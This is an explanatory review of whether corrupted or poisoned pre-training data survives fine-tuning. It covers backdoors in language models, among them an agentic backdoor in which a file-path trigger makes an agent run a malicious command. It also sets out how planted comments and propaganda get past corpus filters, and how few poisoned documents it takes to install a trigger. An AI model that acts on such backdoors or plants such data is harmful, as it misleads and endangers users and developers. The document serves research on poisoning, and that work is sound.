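# Whether corrupted training data in foundation models carries over into fine-tuned models and agents

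## The training pipeline and what it means to inherit a flaw

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad mass of data and that many others then adapt to their own uses. Companies make most chatbots, coding assistants and specialist question-answering tools by training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. A company knows its own examples but usually knows very little about the original data, which runs to trillions of words, mostly from the web. Some of that text is wrong or slanted, and people may have planted some of it. If such flaws survive the later training, every product that starts from the model may carry them.

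### From web page to agent

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The example here is the smaller "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

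Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text corpus. Olmo 3's corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from program code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Nobody picks these documents one by one. Web publishers decided what their pages say, an automatic crawler fetched them, and the developers used rules and small trained classifiers to discard most of them. The developers' pipeline also automatically repeats the highest-rated pages up to seven times.

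The next stage is mid-training on 100 billion tokens, with each source chosen by the developers to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of this material is synthetic (written or rewritten by other models). The material already includes sample instructions and worked reasoning. A short further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant.

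Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 Think uses about 2.3 million of these, with reasoning that mostly comes from other companies' models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model of the same family. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs. Open-ended chat has no such check, so they used another language model to score the answers.

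| Stage | Data | Who chooses it | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, academic papers, code | Authors of the pages, then the developer's filters | 5.93 trillion | 96.6% |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, synthetic maths, code and questions | The developer, source by source | 100 billion | 1.6% |
| Long-context stage | Long academic papers, plus mid-training data | The developer | 50 billion | 0.8% |
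| SFT | Example answers | The developer picks prompts; other models write most answers | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs of answers | The developer picks prompts; two other models answer | Under 5 billion | Under 0.1% |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts | The developer picks prompts; a checker decides what earns reward | About 10 billion | 0.2% |

The token counts for DPO and RLVR are estimates based on the training settings. DPO used pairs of answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, and RLVR ran for 1,400 steps of 512 answers, which averaged about 14,600 tokens each.

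Post-training thus accounts for about 1% of the tokens, but that share is a poor guide to its influence. Later stages make the final changes to the weights and target particular abilities. Mid-training, with under 2% of the tokens, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. Influence also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and at 8 × 10⁻⁸ in DPO.

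An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a terminal or a browser, over many steps. Turning an assistant into an agent takes both more training and additional software. A sister model, Olmo 3 Instruct, is trained on about 228,000 examples of tool use, most of them in environments that a language model simulates. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the software as a surrounding program that interprets the model's output as an action, carries it out and feeds the result back as the next input. The model still only predicts tokens, but the program can now turn a bad prediction into a harmful action, such as deleting a file.

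The company that builds a product usually adds its own fine-tuning stage after these, and may also combine several models. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces one video-captioning system back to multiple open foundation models and warns that inherited flaws sometimes surface months or years after a model's release.

### Five kinds of corruption

Corruption means any flaw in training data, accidental or deliberate, that makes a model worse or biased. Deliberate corruption is called poisoning.

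The simplest kind of flaw is a false fact, such as a wrong date that appears in the corpus often enough for the model to repeat it. People can also plant claims. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when comments under web pages praise one company at the expense of its rival. Leaked test answers are usually true, but they are harmful because they let a model score well on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, without having the ability. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation sets inside ready-made collections that they meant to use for mid-training, and removed them.

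Social and political bias is slanted treatment of groups of people, parties or policies. Behavioural tendencies are habits of reasoning or conduct that appear regardless of topic. For instance, a model may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. This is the framing effect, one of the human-like errors of judgement that *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested for in language models.

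The last kind is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one trigger, an ordinary file path in the user's request, made the agent run a malicious command. The model performed as well as before on other inputs, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor.

Fine-tuning data covers some of these flaws more than others. Thousands of chat examples involve tone and how to speak about groups of people, but hardly any involve the date of a given treaty. A backdoor's secret trigger will almost never appear in clean fine-tuning data, so no example trains the model out of the behaviour it sets off. By that reasoning, backdoors should last longest and social bias should fade soonest. This assumes that fine-tuning changes only what its examples cover, which also needs testing.

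### The early form of the worry

The best-known statement of the problem is in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), the report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models that introduced the term "foundation model". Bommasani and colleagues observed that many applications were coming to depend on a few models. An improvement in one of those models reaches everything that depends on it, but its defects also "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream".

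Taken literally, that sentence means that every defect passes to every adapted model, however the model was adapted. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise says that flaws propagate both when people apply a model to new uses and when they modify it. The same passage also warns that a developer's safeguards may stop working once others fine-tune the model. Earlier training put both the safeguards and the flaws into the weights, so anyone who argues that fine-tuning weakens safeguards but leaves flaws intact has to explain why. One possible explanation is that developers add safeguards late and with little data, while flaws enter early and through a lot of data. That is plausible for a bias found throughout the web, but much less obvious for a flaw that comes from a few hundred planted pages.

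A more careful version appears in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024), which defines the inherited harm as

$$CI = g\big(D_{down},\; f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}),\; A_{down}\big)$$

The pre-trained model, *f*, results from the original data *D_up*, the model *M* and the original training method *A_up*. The function *g* gives the harm after someone adapts that model with new data *D_down* and a new method *A_down*. Because *g* is unspecified, the formula alone can't predict the harm. But it makes inheritance depend on both pre-training and adaptation, and it allows the harm to disappear or grow. Lin's account of the mechanics also suggests this. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge instead of adding a separate filter, which is why two variants of one base model can behave differently.

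### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about inheritance tend to conflate three claims: that most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, that fine-tuning leaves pre-training flaws in place, and that pre-training affects the model's behavior more than fine-tuning does. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger version of the first claim, adding that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering.

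Suppose a base model has learned a hundred thousand claims about the world's cities, all of them true except the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A hotel chain then fine-tunes the model on two thousand sample conversations. All two thousand are in German and end by recommending one of the chain's hotels, and a few name Canberra as the capital of Australia.

Nearly all of the finished model's information about cities still comes from pre-training, but fine-tuning has corrected the error about Sydney. The behaviour a guest would notice first, the German and the hotel recommendations, comes entirely from the two thousand conversations. Without the Canberra examples, the error would probably remain, since nothing else in the new data contradicts it, while fine-tuning would still determine the language and the hotel recommendations. A flaw can therefore persist in a model whose behaviour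 comes mostly from fine-tuning, and knowing that a model learned its geography from the web is not enough to predict whether a particular mistake will last.

### Three ways to test for inheritance

The most direct test is to train a model twice, once with the corrupted data and once without it (the "clean twin"), keeping everything else the same. Graf and colleagues pre-trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text in which planted claims made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. They compared each model with a clean twin of the same size, gave all of them the same SFT on data free of planted claims, and compared them again. Because the planted text is the only systematic difference between the twins, it must have caused any gap larger than chance.

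Clean-twin experiments offer this certainty only for small models, because training a second model is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about $2.75 million, and a twin would roughly double it. The small models also often receive a shorter post-training than a commercial model. The method suits planted flaws better than natural ones, because a researcher can leave out forty invented comments but cannot remove every slanted sentence from six trillion tokens. Researchers therefore cannot build a true clean twin to test a widespread social bias.

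Comparing a base model with the chat version that its developer released takes little compute and can be done with full-size commercial models. It shows how a measured flaw changed over the whole of post-training, but gives much less evidence of where the flaw came from. Itzhak and colleagues compared the two versions of OLMo-7B (an ancestor of Olmo 3) and Google's T5-11B. One bias, the tendency to let prior belief sway a judgement about whether an argument is valid, was close to zero in both base models. After fine-tuning it was strong in both, but in opposite directions. The comparison cannot show whether the new examples created the bias or drew out a leaning already present in the base model's weights. The two versions also often need different prompts, because a base model continues text instead of answering questions, and the prompts may account for part of the change. And since mid-training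 now includes sample instructions, a modern "base" model has already had some assistant training.

To test whether the biases came from pre-training or from instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of the two base models on its own instruction set and on the other model's, three times each with different random seeds. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, so pre-training mattered more.

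This kind of swap tests whether pre-training or fine-tuning has more influence, and the repeated seeds guard against mistaking noise for a pattern. It cannot isolate the effect of a flaw in the data, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training data. The result also depends on what the experimenter chose to swap. Two similar instruction sets on two very different base models will make pre-training look dominant, and the reverse choice would favour fine-tuning. The fine-tuning here was fairly light, since the team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and cut one instruction set from 15 million examples to 350,000. Pre-training different models from scratch would provide stronger evidence, but Itzhak and colleagues judged it too expensive.

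### The retention ratio

With a clean twin at both stages, a single number can express how much of a flaw survives. Let *F* be the corrupted model's score on some test of the flaw and *C* the clean twin's score on the same test. The retention ratio is

$$R = \frac{F_{after} - C_{after}}{F_{before} - C_{before}}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the flaw came through at full strength, and 0 that the test no longer detects it. Above 1, fine-tuning has amplified the flaw; below 0, it has reversed it.

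At the highest dose, for example, Graf and colleagues' smallest model preferred the promoted company in 73.9% of cases before SFT and 63.9% after, while its clean twin did so in 55.3% and 56.5%. The gap between them fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points, so *R* = 7.4 / 18.6, or about 0.40. Subtracting the twin's scores matters because the clean model already leaned slightly towards the promoted companies, and fine-tuning shifted that lean a little. Looking only at the corrupted model would have meant counting both effects as part of the flaw.

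The ratio becomes unreliable when the flaw was weak to begin with, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. It also doesn't show the flaw's absolute size, and a backdoor that keeps a tenth of its strength may still be dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of requests a day. Finally, each ratio is specific to one fine-tuning recipe and one test. The same planted claim can have a high ratio after brief chat training and a low one after longer training, or after training that covers the claim's subject.

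## How corrupted data enters a corpus and how much of it matters

A model can inherit a flaw only if the flaw is in its training corpus, and most web pages never enter that corpus. But developers' filters select pages by form, such as language, length and style, and rarely check whether the content is true.

### From a web page to the training set

If a reader posts a false claim about an airline in a comment on a travel blog, a crawler may never fetch the page, because site owners can block crawlers and many now do. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 28% of the best-maintained sources in C4, an older web corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

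If the crawler fetches the page, it stores the HTML. An extraction program pulls out the main text and drops menus and other boilerplate. Simple rules then reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols, and a language filter rejects pages in the wrong language. A small classifier scores the rest for quality, mostly by how closely they resemble text that the developer considers good. Deduplication removes copies. The filters accept or reject each document as a whole, so a bad comment can get through if it is on the same page as a well-written article.

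Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would get through, by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced the existing comments with planted text in stored copies of such pages, rather than on live sites, and ran the software that extracts text from web pages. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, the collection from which the Olmo 3 corpus comes. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Deduplication of whole documents made no difference,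 presumably because the article above each comment was different. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

The result, about 0.13% of documents, is roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate covers every page that someone could affect by reaching every comment section in the crawl, and does not measure how much planted text is there now. The planted text averaged only 37.5 words, so its share of the tokens would be far smaller. Many comment sections also require an account, and in a separate count by the same team, at most 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without one. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. Graf and colleagues add that commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently,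 and that some sites have defences against automated posting that cannot be seen in a stored page.

Some content visible on a page is not exposed in this way. The same team looked at more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about 6% of the slots contained text, but advertisers had written none of it.

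Many developers now also have a language model rephrase web pages before training, which removes backdoor triggers and random text much more often than fluent false claims. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite several hundred poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages that contained them. Planted harmful answers survived in 70% of their pages, but the trigger meant to produce those answers survived in only 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting can therefore break a backdoor that may be hard to remove later by fine-tuning.

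Earlier research had concentrated on sources that developers were known to use. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that popular image collections were lists of web addresses, some of which had lapsed. They estimated, in a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite, that a buyer could have gained control of 0.01% of either of two large collections by spending about $60 on expired domains. They also argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. According to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier version of the open corpus used for Olmo 3, which implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's corpus is nearer 0.04%, so the same edits would affect less than 0.003% of its tokens. A model's exposure to such edits therefore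 depends heavily on how much weight its developer gives Wikipedia.

### Share or number of documents

Researchers disagree about whether 0.003% is a lot. They used to measure poisoning by the poison rate, the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and typically set it at 0.1% in experiments. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are fairly safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

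Souly and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the clean text and repeated each run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Most models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, about 600 times less than the customary 0.1%.

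They found the same pattern when they taught an existing 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German by resuming its pre-training. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Graf and colleagues found a similar pattern for slanted claims in the models they trained. Roughly 270,000 planted tokens shifted the preference of their smallest base model by 9.5 points and that of a base model eleven times its size by 11.1 points, although the poison rate was ten times lower in the larger model.

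Extra clean text does not dilute the effect of the poison, probably because no clean document contains the trigger, so nothing counteracts the 250 documents that do. This should also make backdoors hard to remove by fine-tuning. A false claim about a well-known subject is different, because a bigger corpus brings more text that contradicts it. The figure of 250 therefore does not necessarily apply to every kind of corruption. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* includes runs at lower poison rates for one such behaviour.

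These models were also trained on less text for their size than commercial ones. A standard research recipe is 20 tokens per weight, but developers now train small models on far more. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on about 850 tokens per weight. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text for a given model only at their two smallest sizes, and only from half the standard recipe to double, or about 40 tokens per weight. Their result makes it unlikely that dilution alone protects a large model, but applying it at 850 tokens per weight is an extrapolation.

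Longer training on clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor. Over at least 1,700 further steps without any poison, its success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how densely the poisoned examples had been packed earlier, but not in a consistent order. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. So two backdoors that look equally strong at the end of poisoning can differ in how long they last. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned base models through chat training.

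### How general damage grows with the dose

A backdoor is a narrow target. Corrupted text can also make a model slightly worse at everything, and here the share of bad data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage by training pairs of Olmo-style models, one clean and one poisoned. They compared the pairs on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

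$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent *a* sets how quickly the damage disappears as the data gets cleaner. Under standard smoothness assumptions it should be 2, because a small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and near the best possible weights the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

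To explain this, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler model exactly. In it, each training example carries information about one of many features, and a few clean examples are extremely informative. A number *q* describes how rare those examples are: the larger it is, the rarer they are. The learner caps the influence of any single example. A high cap keeps more of the useful extremes but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. With the best choice of cap, the damage grows as

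$$\varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)} \ \text{ when clean data is scarce,} \qquad \varepsilon^{\,2-2/q} \ \text{ when it is ample.}$$

When each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example overwhelms the feature it lands on, so the poison rate determines how many features are ruined. When every feature has plenty of examples, each feature receives some poison, but the clean data dilutes it. For *q* = 2, damage scales as the poison rate to the power 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Removing 99% of the poison would therefore cut the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second, whereas the smooth theory predicts a ten-thousandfold cut.

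This doesn't conflict with the finding about 250 documents, because average damage and a working backdoor are different outcomes. A corpus could be so clean that the average damage is too small to measure and still contain a working backdoor. The idea of scarce clean data offers a loose analogy for the backdoor result, since a secret trigger is a feature with no clean examples. The analogy is limited because the exact results apply to an idealised regression problem, the link to language models rests on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave open, and their experiments used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do.

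### A response that no document contains

A search of the corpus can miss a planted behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data.

This is possible because training on a text only adjusts the model's weights, and two texts with no phrase in common can adjust them in similar directions. The team used optimisation to find texts whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of training on the secret itself. They intended the method to protect datasets, since an owner could include such texts in a dataset and later check whether somebody's model had trained on it.

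The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, and poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of their pre-training data. For the largest model, the probability of matching the secret responses so well by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵, and scores on ordinary benchmarks did not fall. The number of poisoned tokens again mattered more than their share. With that number fixed, the 360-million-weight model had the right token among its top 20 guesses 25% of the time after training on either 5 billion or 10 billion tokens, and 20% of the time after 20 billion. Chance would give about 0.04%. Training on another billion clean tokens did not weaken the effect, but those tokens came from the same kind of web text, so this was a milder test than chat training.

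The method is weak as a practical threat because the crafted texts are incoherent, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the texts and think stealthier versions are possible. The experiment still undermines the assumption that developers can rule out having trained a behaviour into a model if they find no trace of it in the corpus.

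### Attempts on real corpora

People outside research are already trying to corrupt training data. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies website owners with a stream of faulty material to serve to AI crawlers. The material is mostly code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). At launch, it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies would filter out the material.

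Zhang and colleagues have since answered part of the second question. They checked samples of the code by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. They then ran the code through the public filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, an open family of code-writing models. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, because it looks like proper code, which is what they check for.

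Much less is known about how far the material has spread. Zhang and colleagues followed Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. In Common Crawl they found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit. In FineWeb, a filtered corpus that developers train on, they found a single tarpit page. The 564 documents are not comparable to Souly and colleagues' 250, which all trained a model to give the same response to the same trigger, because a collection of unrelated bugs doesn't train it to do anything in particular. Scattered errors of this kind cause general damage, and 564 documents among billions would cause very little. But the search covered only addresses that people had made public, so the true number is probably higher.

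### The Pravda network

The most prominent case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic became known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

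Many accounts took this as proof that the propaganda was in the models' training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes this claim in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes describes Pravda as "infiltrating the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", which is separate from training data. A chatbot with web search can fetch a Pravda page while answering and repeat its claims, even if the model's weights contain nothing from the network. Blocking the site would stop that immediately, but it wouldn't remove claims already in the weights, which every model built on the same base could inherit.

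A 2026 hoax shows how quickly the first route can work. Members of a data-poisoning Reddit group posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a time. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that the answer seemed to have been corrected. An error that appears and disappears within about ten weeks is much more consistent with a search tool reading live pages than with pre-training.

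Sceptics of grooming have a fairly strong case. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence for it. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to UTS (2025), which quotes the study's figures, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. These references clustered in answers to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns, and most were there to debunk the claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the models had absorbed the propaganda in training, it should also appear in answers to general questions. They blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except dubious pages.

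Thirteen prompts is a small sample, and the gap between 5% and 33% may largely reflect which questions each team asked. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research in which hostile states appeared to target data voids deliberately, so a data void does not rule out intent. Counting cited websites can detect only retrieval, because a model that learned a claim in training has no page to cite.

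It remains plausible that Pravda's text has entered training data. The sites are open to crawlers, and Riddle Russia reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found links to them inserted systematically into Wikipedia articles. Fluent news prose also tends to survive filtering and rewriting. But finding the pages in a corpus would not show that they changed a model's answers. To show that, researchers would need to question models with web search switched off and, ideally, compare them with otherwise identical models trained without the pages. Neither NewsGuard's audit nor the sceptics' study made that comparison, so the evidence for Pravda's influence on chatbots so far concerns retrieval.

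## Evidence that fine-tuning mostly draws on what pre-training built

If fine-tuning mostly selects from what a model has already learned, most flaws from pre-training should remain in the finished model, even if they rarely appear in ordinary use. If fine-tuning instead builds much of the model's knowledge and skill, it has more opportunity to overwrite those flaws. Researchers have mostly studied this question by testing useful abilities rather than flaws, especially mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

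### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea that post-training adds little its name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Under this hypothesis, alignment (the training that makes a model an assistant) only teaches the model which style and format to use with people.

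"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

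That 2023 result established that a good base model needs very little fine-tuning to become a usable assistant. It was weaker evidence about where the model's knowledge came from, because the judges only chose between pairs of answers and may have chosen partly on style.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model answer 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model everything up to that point and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. For Llama 2, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that fine-tuning shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Fine-tuning hardly shifted the words that carried facts. Lin and colleagues also found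 that a fixed prompt with three example answers could make a strong base model perform about as well as its fine-tuned version, without any further training.

However, counting tokens understates what fine-tuning does. A single "cannot" near the start of an answer determines whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions, and the base model in this test always continued from an opening written by the chat model. Both studies also date from a time when post-training was much lighter. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Think has about 2,300 times as many examples as LIMA's.

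### A version that can be tested

The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a length in bits. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

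The information needed to adapt a model to a task can be measured as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score, not counting the model itself. The program has to contain everything used to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model.

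One of the tasks is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. So the complexity of GSM8K at 72.2%, given this model, is at most 4,358 bits. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, and programs much longer than that brought no substantial further gain.

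These numbers support a narrower hypothesis than the one in *LIMA*: for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough to get high performance out of a pre-trained model. This doesn't imply that fine-tuning teaches nothing, or that a few examples bring out everything a model could do. The measured lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which may have taken a lot of data and computing.

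The same team compared models before and after post-training. The best score they could get from the smaller Olmo 3 on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training, but the pre-trained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach an ability that pre-training has already made possible. Part of the effect may arise because the developers included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data.

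Because 545 bytes can more than double a base model's score, a low score is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. The same reasoning suggests that a model can have a flaw and still pass an ordinary test for it. This is an extrapolation, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only useful abilities.

### The case that post-training adds more

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance on many tasks, including mathematics, kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples. This contradicts the original hypothesis as critics had read it, which was that fine-tuning would soon stop improving performance after a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't dispute the finding. They included the target score in their definition because the last few points on a task may need a great deal of information.

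Their own results partly support the critics. With SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, they could reach at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pre-trained version, even with programs several gigabytes long, compared with 82.8% from the post-trained version. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, likewise found that the amount of fine-tuning data mattered. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on maths problems, first with one worked solution per problem and then with about 23. With one solution per problem, it solved about as many test problems within 32 tries as a model trained by reinforcement learning, and with about 23 it solved more.

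Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) also challenged the hypothesis in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They counted an ability as superficial only if a model could gain it through changes to its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of token. Reasoning was not superficial by that standard, because retraining only the last layer gave poor results on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and that other short programs do much better. Their reply is convincing, but it shows only that a small amount of information is enough to adapt a model, not that the change inside the network is shallow.

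"Almost entirely" is therefore too strong for mathematics. Gains from more post-training data also don't show whether that data displaces anything the model learned earlier, which matters more for inherited flaws.

### World models and new facts

Facts may behave differently from skills. A world model here means the internal representation of facts and relations that a model uses to make predictions. Researchers look for one by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover facts about the world from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes could tell which squares were black, white or empty. When the team altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*,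 recovered the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2, which had learned them from ordinary text.

A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it consistently. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces fitted no sensible law of gravity, and the law they implied changed from one sample of data to another. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned the new task easily. This model had predicted orbits using shortcuts that worked for little else.

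How a model stores a fact affects how easily fine-tuning can correct it. For example, a model might have learned that Sydney is Australia's capital. If it stores the capital in one place and uses that entry for every answer, correcting the entry would fix them all. If it relies on many separate shortcuts, fine-tuning might fix its answer to the direct question but leave Sydney as the seat of government in a travel itinerary. The evidence so far suggests that models have structured knowledge in some areas and rely on shortcuts in others.

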